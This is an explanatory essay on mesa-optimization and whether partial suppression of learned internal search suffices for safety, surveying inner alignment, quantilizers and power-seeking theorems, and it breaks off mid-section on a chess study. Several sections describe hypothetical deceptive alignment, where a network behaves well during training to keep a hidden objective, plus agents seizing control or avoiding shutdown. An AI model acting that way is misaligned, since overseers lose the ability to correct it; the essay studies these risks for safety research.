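# Must mesa-optimization be stopped completely, or is partial suppression enough?

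## What is mesa-optimization, and why ask whether it must be stopped completely?

Mesa-optimization is when training produces a neural network that does some optimizing of its own. Engineers choose an objective, such as winning games or predicting text, and a training process adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until its outputs score well. That process is usually gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that improves the score. The resulting network may be a large collection of rules of thumb, or it may be a system that searches, which means it predicts the results of various options and picks whichever does best by some standard. The engineers never set that inner standard directly, so it may differ from the objective they chose.

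Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named mesa-optimization and introduced most of its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer. If the network it produces itself searches among options, that network is a mesa-optimizer. They intend "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer sits one level above another optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the base optimizer that produced it. The base optimizer evaluates networks by the training objective, while the mesa-optimizer evaluates its options by its own objective, called the mesa-objective.

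Suppose a network learns to play chess. Its input is a board position, its output is a move, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Training favours versions of the network that win. A network could win by using learned heuristics, which are rules that give good answers without comparing possible futures, such as bringing the knights out early or keeping the queen off squares that a pawn attacks. It could also win by looking ahead. Within the forward pass, it would represent a candidate move, the likely reply and the position after that, do the same for other candidates, and play the move that leads to the best result. Of these two networks, only the one that looks ahead is a mesa-optimizer, though both might play identical moves for a long time.

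Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a base optimizer doesn't have to produce a model that searches. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess was different. The best chess programs of the time used a tree search written by programmers, and a network that learned to play well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series fit the same description, with text in place of the board. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the basic form of training, the network receives human writing cut off at some point, and the base optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. That objective does not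 directly reward planning, but human writing includes records of chess games, and a network that can look ahead on the board may be better at predicting a strong player's next move.

### What counts as an optimizer

Under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Producing good results does not make a system an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally optimizes nothing itself. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, based on the kind of algorithm it runs, rather than to a smaller agent inside it.

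Training mostly selects on behaviour, but Evan Hubinger argued in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) for looking at a network's internals as well. A network that searches and a network full of heuristics can behave identically on every training example but very differently on new ones, which are the cases that worry him. The kind of network that training produces will depend on its built-in biases, for instance toward simple solutions, and those biases act on the network's internals. Estimating how often they lead to an optimizer therefore requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like from within.

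This definition has problems, which the 2019 paper partly acknowledges. It says that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that researchers' limited ability to read neural networks makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. It also assumes that search provides enough structure for a coherent objective, while admitting that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Abram Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* goes further and argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search. The choice of definition affects what "stopping mesa-optimization completely" would mean. Under the strict definition, engineers could achieve it by removing all explicit search, even if the network still pursued a goal by some other means. A looser definition would require them to remove that goal pursuit too.

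### When the two objectives come apart

The framework raises two questions. The first is under what circumstances training produces networks that are optimizers. The second is what objectives those optimizers will have and how to align them.

The second question is the problem of inner alignment, which is whether the mesa-objective matches the training objective. Outer alignment is a separate problem, which is whether the training objective matches what the engineers want. For example, the makers of a chess network might want it to give beginners an instructive game but train it only to win. That network has an outer alignment problem even if its mesa-objective is exactly to win.

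Inner alignment can fail without any sign of it during training. Suppose that in all of the chess network's training games, the side that captures more material goes on to win. A network that searches for moves that win the game and one that searches for moves that win material will both score well, and the base optimizer cannot distinguish them because it selects only on scores. But in a position where the only winning line sacrifices the queen, the material-seeking network will calculate accurately, keep the queen and lose. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the two objectives agree on the training data but not reliably beyond it. Their example is a maze in which every door is red during training, so an agent may learn to seek either doors or red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

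In this failure, unlike ordinary error, the model keeps its skill. In his interview with AXRP, Hubinger described a maze-solver trained on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it may get lost, which is a failure of capability. Or it may navigate expertly, but to the arrow instead of the exit.

The 2019 paper also uses biological evolution as an analogy, but warns against taking it too far. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced human brains that plan toward other goals, such as food, comfort and company, and some people decide not to have children.

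Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves as its trainers want during training in order to pursue a different objective later. The material-seeking chess network could do this if its mesa-objective counted material captured in all future games as well as the present one, and if it had learned that training alters networks that lose. Its search would then favour winning for as long as training lasts, because an altered network captures less material in the long run. Hubinger and colleagues give a numerical example on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible, and the base optimizer can change the agent only during the first two episodes. An agent that heads for B at the start is changed and reaches B only once, whereas one that goes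 to A in the first two episodes keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

According to the paper, deceptive alignment requires three conditions: the mesa-objective has to extend across changes to the weights, the network has to have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it has to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. If any of these is missing, the network has no reason to pretend to share the training objective. A partial measure might therefore remove one condition and leave the network's internal search in place. The paper suggests limiting the network's access to information about its training objective, but expresses doubt about how far this can go, since many advanced systems will have to work in environments full of such information.

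All of this was hypothetical in 2019. The paper states that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and it leaves open whether later systems would.

### The appeal of prevention

Preventing mesa-optimizers altogether is attractive because it would avoid these problems. A network that does not search for options that score well on some inner objective has no mesa-objective that needs to be aligned, could be pseudo-aligned, or could be protected by deception. Hubinger and colleagues argue that developers might be able to build safe and highly capable systems without solving inner alignment, provided they can prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. If they cannot do so reliably, they will need to solve both inner and outer alignment.

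Engineers can write down a training objective, or train a second model to supply one, but they can't directly specify a mesa-objective. They can only keep the networks whose outputs score well and hope that the right goal produced those outputs. Preventing mesa-optimization would avoid this problem, which is called inner alignment.

The paper discusses ways of making mesa-optimizers less likely, such as keeping tasks narrow or penalizing long computations. But making a mesa-optimizer less likely to appear is different from making it weaker. A developer might halve the number of training runs that produce a planning network, or might let every run produce one but ensure that none can plan more than two moves ahead. Prevention in the 2019 framework mostly means reducing the chance that mesa-optimizers appear. The idea that the strength of the planning might also matter came up the following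 year, in an argument about GPT.

### The 2020 exchange

John Maxwell began the discussion with a post on an online forum for alignment research, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model. He argued that next-token prediction rewards lookahead. Suppose a rhyming poem about cheeses breaks off where "orange" looks like the most probable next word. Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a poet who had thought about the following line would probably have chosen another word, perhaps "marigold". A network that followed each candidate a few words further would adjust its probabilities and predict the real poem better, and gradient descent would push the weights toward whatever internal structure makes such predictions. Maxwell said he did not know how often cases like this come up, and he allowed that a heuristic about which words are easy to rhyme might usually take less computation.

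Maxwell worried that a network that had learned to look ahead could reuse that ability in other contexts. If the training text contains chess problems of the form "Black to move and win in six", for example, the network can use lookahead to search for games in which Black wins. It is then planning toward a stated goal, although nobody trained it to plan. Maxwell could not say where else the ability might turn up. He proposed either training the network to fill gaps in the middle of a text or blocking the weight updates that favour lookahead. He also remarked in passing that mesa-optimization is probably not all-or-nothing, and that it would matter how refined the ability had become and how readily the network used it.

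David Krueger, commenting under his former username capybaralet, disagreed with much of this, though he said he had not yet read the post. Krueger is a machine learning and AI safety researcher whom Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. He doubted that lookahead would help a network that already gives the correct probabilities for the next token, because those probabilities already account for the likely continuations. He granted that computing them in a single forward pass might sometimes involve something like a search. But he did not think internal lookahead was a concern until it began to consider things outside the intended software environment, such as the hardware or human beings.

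Maxwell asked whether there was an easy way to detect when that had started, or to restrict lookahead to particular domains. If not, he thought it might be easier to prevent mesa-optimization in the first place.

Krueger thought that stopping mesa-optimization completely seemed "mad hard". He thought the best approach was to manage incentives, which means arranging training so that the network has no reason to influence the world to get a better score. He guessed that this would keep working up to "something like 1,000,000x human intelligence", though probably not forever.

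Maxwell replied that the choice was not binary and that stopping mesa-optimization "incompletely" seemed "pretty useful". He also didn't think it would be very hard, and had several ideas for how to do it. He was less hopeful about managing incentives, partly because training is somewhat random and may produce a planner that the incentives do not favour. He thought methods that detect mesa-optimization or deprive it of computation need only work reasonably well to make an accidental mesa-optimizer more likely to be incompetent than competent. Krueger answered that managing incentives could in practice include restricting lookahead to particular domains, and said he thought they were talking past each other.

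Krueger's claim was about how hard it is to eliminate mesa-optimization, and Maxwell's was about the value of reducing it, so both could be right. Neither said how much reduction would be enough, or how to find out.

### Three possible answers

Neither man argued that safety requires complete prevention, but a case for it follows from the 2019 framework. Hubinger told AXRP that the real problem is actions so bad that no later correction, such as retraining a model or shutting it down, can undo them. If one competent mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective could take such an action, and deceptive alignment could hide that objective until then, making mesa-optimizers like it rarer or weaker would not remove this danger. On this view, safety requires preventing mesa-optimization completely or, failing that, solving inner alignment.

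A more optimistic answer is that partial suppression is enough. Partial suppression here means any measure that weakens, shortens, confines or redirects internal optimization without eliminating it. On this view, serious harm requires competence, reach and a motive. A chess network that searches only two moves ahead, or can plan only about chess, or gains nothing by affecting anything beyond the board, is unlikely to deceive its trainers or escape their control. Krueger's hopes for incentive management come close to this answer, though he expected that approach to reach a limit.

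Partial suppression may also help without being enough on its own to justify calling a system safe. It might make disaster less likely or delay it, yet leave a residual risk (the chance of serious harm that remains with a measure in place) that is too large or too poorly measured to accept without other protections. Maxwell commits himself to no more than this by saying "pretty useful".

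## Does risk fall as internal optimization gets weaker?

The case for partial suppression depends on two assumptions: that internal optimization comes in degrees, and that less of it means less risk. The first assumption is fairly easy to defend. The second holds for some ways of weakening an optimizer but not others, and a weaker optimizer can do more harm than a stronger one.

### Ways to be a weaker planner

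Maxwell remarked that mesa-optimization probably varies by degree, both in how refined the ability is and in how readily the network uses it. It can also vary in how far ahead the network looks, how many options it compares and how wide a range of domains it covers.

A chess network might look two moves ahead or ten, and compare every legal move or only three promising ones. It might be able to plan only about the board, or also about its opponent and the computer it runs on. It might be better or worse at predicting replies and choosing which moves to examine. And it might plan before every move, or play by learned heuristics and plan only in unusual positions.

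A limit on one of these quantities does not determine the others. Suppose each position offers 30 legal moves and the network has enough computation to evaluate 900 final positions. If it examines every move, it can look two steps ahead, because 30 × 30 = 900. If it has learned to discard all but three moves in each position, it can look six steps ahead by evaluating only 3⁶ = 729 final positions. Training under such a cap on computation would also favour this kind of selective search.

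### Selection and control

A measure can also weaken a network's search without weakening its effect on the world. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 framework, distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A selection process, such as a program comparing a thousand possible chess moves, evaluates many options and outputs the best. A control process, such as a thermostat, gets only one path through the world, and each action affects which actions are available later.

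Demski arranges examples from the least agent-like to the most. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment, though it has no apparent target represented inside it. A guided missile may predict where its target is going and steer by a formula, without comparing plans. A chess program has to play one real game well, which is a control problem, and it does this by searching through imagined games. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

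The strength of selection is fairly easy to define. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities, so a search that finds one of the best ten options among a million is stronger than one that finds one of the best thousand. Control is harder to measure because the controller takes only one path, so measuring it requires a judgment about what else could have happened. When a controller contains a search, Demski assesses the search by the value of the options it finds within its own model of the world, and the controller by what it achieves in the real environment. If a network searches half as much but its model of the world improves, it may steer the world more effectively. Demski presents the distinction between selection and control informally and admits to being somewhat confused about it, but this point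 about weaker search does not depend on a precise definition.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search, through heuristic search and methods such as binary search, to calculus, decision trees and lookup tables. Methods further along this continuum search less, but they are not necessarily less effective. For example, a brute-force search for the lowest point of a parabola might test a million values and come close, whereas calculus gives the exact answer without testing any. Demski concludes that a system that searches and one that does not are equally concerning if they are equally effective. A partial measure therefore reduces risk only if it makes the network worse at pursuing its mesa-objective, which reducing search may not do.

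### Three risk curves

The risk of serious harm might be proportional to the strength of a network's internal optimization, so that halving the strength halves the risk. Or the risk might barely change until the strength drops below some level. It might even rise over part of the range as the optimizer gets weaker.

A proportional fall in risk is most plausible when a network plans less often. If it plans in response to one request in ten, and each instance carries the same small chance of harm, then getting it to plan for only one request in a hundred cuts the expected harm tenfold. But the remaining instances could be more dangerous than the ones removed. A deceptively aligned network, for example, might plan only when it has an opportunity to escape control.

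An invented example shows how a threshold can arise. An agent can either do its assigned work, earning 1 point per step, or spend 10 steps gaining control of its environment, earning nothing, and then earn 3 points per step. The agent looks H steps ahead and picks the option with the higher total. Work earns H points. If H is greater than 10, gaining control earns 3(H − 10) points, which is more than H only when H is greater than 15, so the agent does its assigned work at shorter horizons and gains control at longer ones.

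| Lookahead (H) | Points from work | Points from gaining control | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 270 | Gain control |
| 50 | 50 | 120 | Gain control |
| 16 | 16 | 18 | Gain control |
| 14 | 14 | 12 | Work |

Cutting the agent's lookahead from 100 steps to 50 doesn't change its choice, but cutting it to 14 removes its motive to gain control. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of where a threshold would lie in any real system.

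The threshold also depends on how skilled the agent is. If gaining control takes c steps and then earns r points per step, where r is greater than 1, seeking control scores higher when H exceeds rc/(r − 1). With c = 10 and r = 3, the threshold is 15. For an agent skilled enough to gain control in 4 steps, it is only 6, so a 14-step limit that was safe for the less skilled agent no longer works. A larger reward also lowers the threshold, but never below c, because an agent that looks no more than c steps ahead foresees no reward from gaining control.

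A real environment might offer several opportunities to gain control. If three different routes take 10, 30 and 60 steps, and each then earns 3 points per step, the lookahead thresholds are 15, 45 and 90 steps. Cutting the lookahead from 100 to 50 rules out the slowest route and leaves the other two. Across many deployments with different opportunities, risk might decline fairly smoothly as lookahead shrinks, because the thresholds differ. But in a single deployment where any of the routes would lead to disaster, the lookahead must be below the lowest threshold to rule them all out.

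In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate this kind of threshold in advance. Their argument concerns how strongly training optimizes a general-purpose AI system, not search inside a network, but the difficulty is similar. Developers train on a proxy for what they want, and the trained model satisfies even the proxy imperfectly. The model may still do roughly what they intended under mild optimization, but strong optimization can turn its behaviour against their intentions, a severe form of Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the gaps between intention, proxy and model, developers cannot tell harmless gaps from those that lead to this reversal.

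They conclude that AI development needs a principled limit on optimization. This supports a cap, but their reasoning also makes it hard to know where to set one. They argue from other researchers' mathematical results about when proxies fail, rather than from measurements. They describe severe failure under strong optimization as plausibly the default, not as inevitable.

### When weaker is worse

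Adding one option to the invented example makes risk fall and then rise again as the lookahead shortens. Suppose the agent can also strip its environment for 8 points immediately, after which it earns nothing. With a lookahead of 12, work earns 12 points, stripping earns 8 and gaining control earns 6, so the agent works. With a lookahead of 5, work earns only 5, so the agent strips the environment. The agent behaves well only when its lookahead is between 8 and 15 steps, so an engineer who cut it from 12 to 5 as an extra precaution would cause the damage.

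The short-sighted agent may still be safer. Operators can probably notice and stop an agent that wrecks its environment more easily than one that has gained control of it. Counting harmful actions would not capture this difference, because the count could rise while the chance of an irreversible disaster fell.

Weakening a network's planning may also affect which mesa-objective it learns. In *Gradations*, Demski argues that a strategy without search especially needs a goal that simplifies the problem rather than restating it, and is therefore less likely to have the goal its trainers wanted. The argument plausibly extends to shallow search. A chess network that looks two moves ahead can rarely see the end of the game from the opening, so it can choose between moves using the goal of capturing material but not the goal of winning. Limiting lookahead could therefore make the material-seeking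 network from the earlier example more likely, while making it a weaker player. Penalties on computing time may have a similar side effect.

### A design with a guaranteed limit

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, an agent that is a weaker optimizer on purpose, and its definition implies a mathematical limit on the harm it can do. Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted an alternative to maximizers, which always choose the action with the highest expected score. The abstract of her paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

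A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each available action. For trading, this might be the probability that an ordinary human trader would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one plan from it at random. If q is 1, it behaves like the human traders, and if q is 1/100, it draws from their most profitable 1% of plans. As q gets smaller, the quantilizer comes closer to a maximizer, so q corresponds to the size of the target in Yudkowsky's measure.

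Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling it makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before. The other plans get a probability of zero. No plan, harmful or not, can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the human traders. If c(a) is the cost of plan a and is never negative, multiplying each plan's cost by its probability and adding up the results gives:

*Expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.*

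Suppose one human trading plan in 10,000 causes a crash costing $1 million, and the others cost nothing. The expected cost of a human plan is then $100. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 has an expected cost of at most $10,000. It reaches that limit if every crash-causing plan is among the most profitable 1%, because one draw in a hundred then causes a crash. With q = 1/10, the limit is $1,000. A maximizer has no such limit and might choose a crash-causing plan every time.

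The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Costs must not be negative. Suppose half the plans cause $100 of harm and the other half prevent $100 of harm. The base distribution then has an expected cost of zero, but the harmful plans could be the profitable ones, and a quantilizer with q = 1/2 would choose only those.
- The base distribution has to be fairly safe already, since the guarantee is only relative to it.
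- A plan has to cost the same whoever chooses it. A trade that is harmless when a few people make it might not be harmless when an AI system makes it thousands of times.
- The quantilizer has to choose a whole plan at once. If it chooses each of ten successive steps with q = 1/10, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰.

Even when these assumptions hold, the actual harm may not fall in proportion to 1/q, because only the guaranteed limit on it does. If the plans that cause a crash all rank in the top 10% but outside the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 never causes a crash, while a weaker one with q = 1/10 sometimes does.

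Taylor's design gives partial suppression some support, because it shows that an optimizer can be both limited and useful, with a calculable bound on harm. But that bound depends on q and the base distribution, which engineers choose. They have no equivalent settings for a search that gradient descent has built inside a network, so a mesa-optimizer doesn't come with the same guarantee just because it is weak.

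### Farsightedness and power

Results on power-seeking are less encouraging. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in Markov decision processes, simplified environments with a finite set of states. The action an agent chooses in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy chooses actions that earn the most reward over time. The discount rate, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

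Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could earn from there across many reward functions. A state from which the agent can reach many others usually has more power than one where the agent has been shut down. To define what "most" reward functions favour, they take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

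"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that when one action offers a copy of every option another action offers, and possibly more, the action with more options tends to be optimal. This holds at every discount rate, but it requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. In the paper's main example, an agent can go left or right, and going right leads to more options. At a discount rate of 0, only the reward in the next state matters, so left and right are equally likely to be best if all the rewards come independently from the same distribution. At any rate strictly between 0 and 1, going right tends to be optimal. Making the agent somewhat less farsighted therefore doesn't remove the tendency in this environment.

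Turner and colleagues' results about shutdown apply to a wider range of environments but require a discount rate of 1, which in this framework means that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to avoid any one state it can never leave, such as shutdown, if it could settle in several other states instead. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at discount rates close to 1.

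The invented control example also has a threshold if the agent discounts future rewards instead of ignoring everything after H steps. With a discount factor of γ, work is worth 1/(1 − γ) points and gaining control is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). Gaining control is worth more when γ¹⁰ exceeds 1/3, or when γ is above about 0.896. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 therefore doesn't change the agent's choice, but lowering it to 0.85 makes the agent work.

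The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't measure how large any danger is. They count reassignments of reward, but designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick a reassignment at random. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Even then, gaining power is not always optimal. In one environment that Turner and colleagues construct, the action that leads to more power has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal under random rewards.

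### Agents that do not optimize hard

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power extends well beyond optimal policies, so slight suppression may not remove it. In one example, the paper simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three possible outcomes. Pac-Man can die immediately, or he can survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in only two of the six, so an agent that maximizes utility survives in the other four.

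The important property is retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it favours death, swapping the utilities of the outcomes can make it favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that larger sets of outcomes have this advantage under all of the following rules:

- choosing the best option, or choosing at random among several equally good ones;
- choosing the worst option;
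- choosing at random, with exponentially higher probabilities for options with higher utility (Boltzmann rationality);
- drawing k options at random and choosing the best of those;
- choosing at random among options above some threshold, which they call satisficing;
- quantilizing, if the base distribution gives every option the same probability.

More generally, the result covers any rule that chooses using only the options' expected utilities. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many utility assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

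For the Pac-Man example, five rules compare as follows. The satisficer accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3.

| Decision rule | Assignments favouring survival | Ties | Assignments favouring death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Choose the worst | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisfice | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
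| Ignore utility and choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average chance of survival is the same for all five. Across the six assignments, each outcome has each utility equally often, so each outcome receives a third of the choices on average. Two of the three outcomes involve survival. Weakening the agent's preference for high utility doesn't change this. The tendency is a poor measure of danger because, by the same arithmetic, an agent that ignores its goals entirely has it too.

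This also explains why quantilizers can appear on both sides of the argument. Taylor's quantilizer limits how much more likely harm becomes relative to a base distribution, which might come from cautious humans. Turner and Tadepalli use a uniform base distribution over outcomes, two-thirds of which already involve survival. Their theorem does not cover a quantilizer based on human behaviour.

Even the random decision-maker in these proofs is highly capable, because it picks a final outcome at random and then reliably brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their theorem therefore applies to agents that are less selective about which outcome they pursue. It doesn't cover agents that are worse at reaching outcomes, and partial suppression could help more if it weakened agents in that way.

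Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of the video game Montezuma's Revenge supports this. The player starts in one room of a temple and can collect keys, swords and other items, many of which are in other rooms. They consider reward functions that give points for each kind of item. An older learning algorithm called DQN didn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of points could train it to leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In 2022, they similarly attributed the lack of danger from contemporary agents to their inability to learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. This suggests a threshold in competence,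 although their argument about the game is only partly formal and extending it to the real world is speculative.

The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network will seek power. Retargetability is a property of the training process, but the trained network is what acts. To connect the two, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly trained agent may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals. They acknowledge that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. They also list cases in which their results are not concerning or do not apply: the agent's goals match human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or only its immediate actions are retargetable, not the final outcomes. They consider the last kind of agent less worrying but also less useful in practice. If engineers cut a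 planner's lookahead to a single step, it would be close to this case and would probably lose some usefulness too.

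## How much do trained networks plan internally, and could all of it be prevented?

Mesa-optimization would be much harder to prevent completely if networks learned to plan wherever planning was useful than if they rarely did. In 2019, researchers had only theoretical arguments about which to expect. Since then, several groups have examined the internals of trained networks and found planning in some of them, mostly over short distances.

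### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues assume that performing well at a task takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The base optimizer can supply these bits during training by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can supply them when it runs by searching for a good action. A search only has to solve the current situation, while a heuristic has to work in every situation the network meets, so search should be most useful when situations differ a lot.

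They express this in a small model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the base optimizer has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own optimization costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer spends the rest on heuristics, divided among the N kinds of situation, so each situation receives this many bits in total:

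*(P − f(x))/N + x*

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. For example, with the invented values P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where building the search uses the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best internal optimization (x) | Heuristic tuning per situation | Total | Total with heuristics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
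| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With these values, keeping tasks narrow weakens internal optimization but never removes it. But if a network needs 400 bits of machinery before its search does anything useful, internal search is only worthwhile when N is greater than 40, and a developer could prevent it by keeping N below 40. Such a minimum is plausible. Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all. Gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, might then never reach such an algorithm, even where it would work well.

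Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. In the online discussion of their work, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the assumption that building a search takes the same effort however diverse the environment is. He argued that a practical search relies on knowledge of its domain, so a good search for a diverse environment should take more effort to build.

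Their other main argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact way to encode complicated behaviour. A general procedure for solving mazes takes up much less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours compactness strongly enough, a network trained on a single maze could learn to solve all mazes.

Large networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, can represent more algorithms, including searches. Training a network to predict people may also encourage search, because people pursue goals, and a network that can reason about how they optimize could use the same mechanisms to optimize for itself. Language models meet several of these conditions, since they are large and learn from very diverse text written by people. However, developers in 2019 spent far more computation on training a network than on running it,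 which favored working out good heuristics during training over searching at run time.

### The case for heuristics

A short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, takes a few lines to write but needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses this distinction between length and speed against the 2019 compression argument. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size rather than looking for the shortest program. In his illustration, that computation has at most 50 serial steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for a better heuristic, so he expects trained networks to search much less than the compression argument suggests.

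Vendrov allows for exceptions. Tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomized mazes, may have no good heuristic, and training on them may well produce a search. His argument also doesn't rule out control processes in Demski's sense.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that search should mean general problem-solving, a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. Good methods of this kind examine few candidates. People solving a hard problem, for example, mostly think about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, but he preferred not to call this search. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "search", but it still matters for safety because a network that rarely enumerates options could be a very capable planner. Demski's point that equally effective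 systems are equally concerning would apply to such a network.

Shah made the stronger claim that a large enough set of heuristics could reach any level of performance. Another commenter invented a game to refute it. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled value with no usable relationship to the original. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. No known heuristic would help a player choose a letter, so a good player has to work through the possible continuations (2¹⁰ = 1,024 at the start). Shah accepted the example and restricted his claim to "realistic" tasks, though he said he did not know how to define them.

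### Does predicting text reward lookahead?

Ordinary text is much less orderly than a board game. In a comment on Maxwell's 2020 post, nostalgebraist compared predicting it to forecasting the weather, where even an excellent forecaster of the next step does little better than guessing a few steps ahead. Writers add things that readers couldn't have predicted from the earlier text, and the network lacks information about who is writing. If a network predicts each token correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get five tokens in a row right about 8% of the time and ten in a row about 0.6%.

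Lookahead can be useful without predicting exact words. A network writing a poem might only need to predict whether a rhyme will be available. Maxwell made a similar point in reply to nostalgebraist, arguing that lookahead only has to improve the probabilities for the next word, which it can do without being accurate about the distant future.

Krueger's objection, that an ideal next-token predictor gains nothing from lookahead, follows from the rules of probability. The probability of a word is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

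*P(next word) = sum over all continuations of P(next word and continuation)*

A predictor that already has the correct value on the left side of the equation can't improve it by using the terms on the right. Maxwell replied that real networks never predict perfectly, so training can still reward a structure that improves their predictions.

Maxwell's cheese poem shows how lookahead can help. Suppose that a network considers only "orange" and "marigold", and gives "orange" a probability of 75% based on the preceding words. Looking ahead, it estimates that a poet could complete the rhyme 5% of the time after "orange" and 80% of the time after "marigold". Multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for "orange" and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for "marigold". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 16% and 84%. A heuristic against words that have few rhymes could give a similar answer with less computation,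 so his reply doesn't establish that gradient descent will produce lookahead rather than the heuristic.

### Chess

Chess programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero combine a tree search, written by programmers, with a policy network that suggests promising moves. The policy network learns to imitate the result of the search. Vendrov guessed that the policy network did not search internally, but said he was confused about the case.

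Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine of this type. They switched off the external search, so the network had to choose a move in one forward pass. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not, each with a single best line of play. They call Leela's move the first move, the opponent's reply the second and Leela's next move the third.

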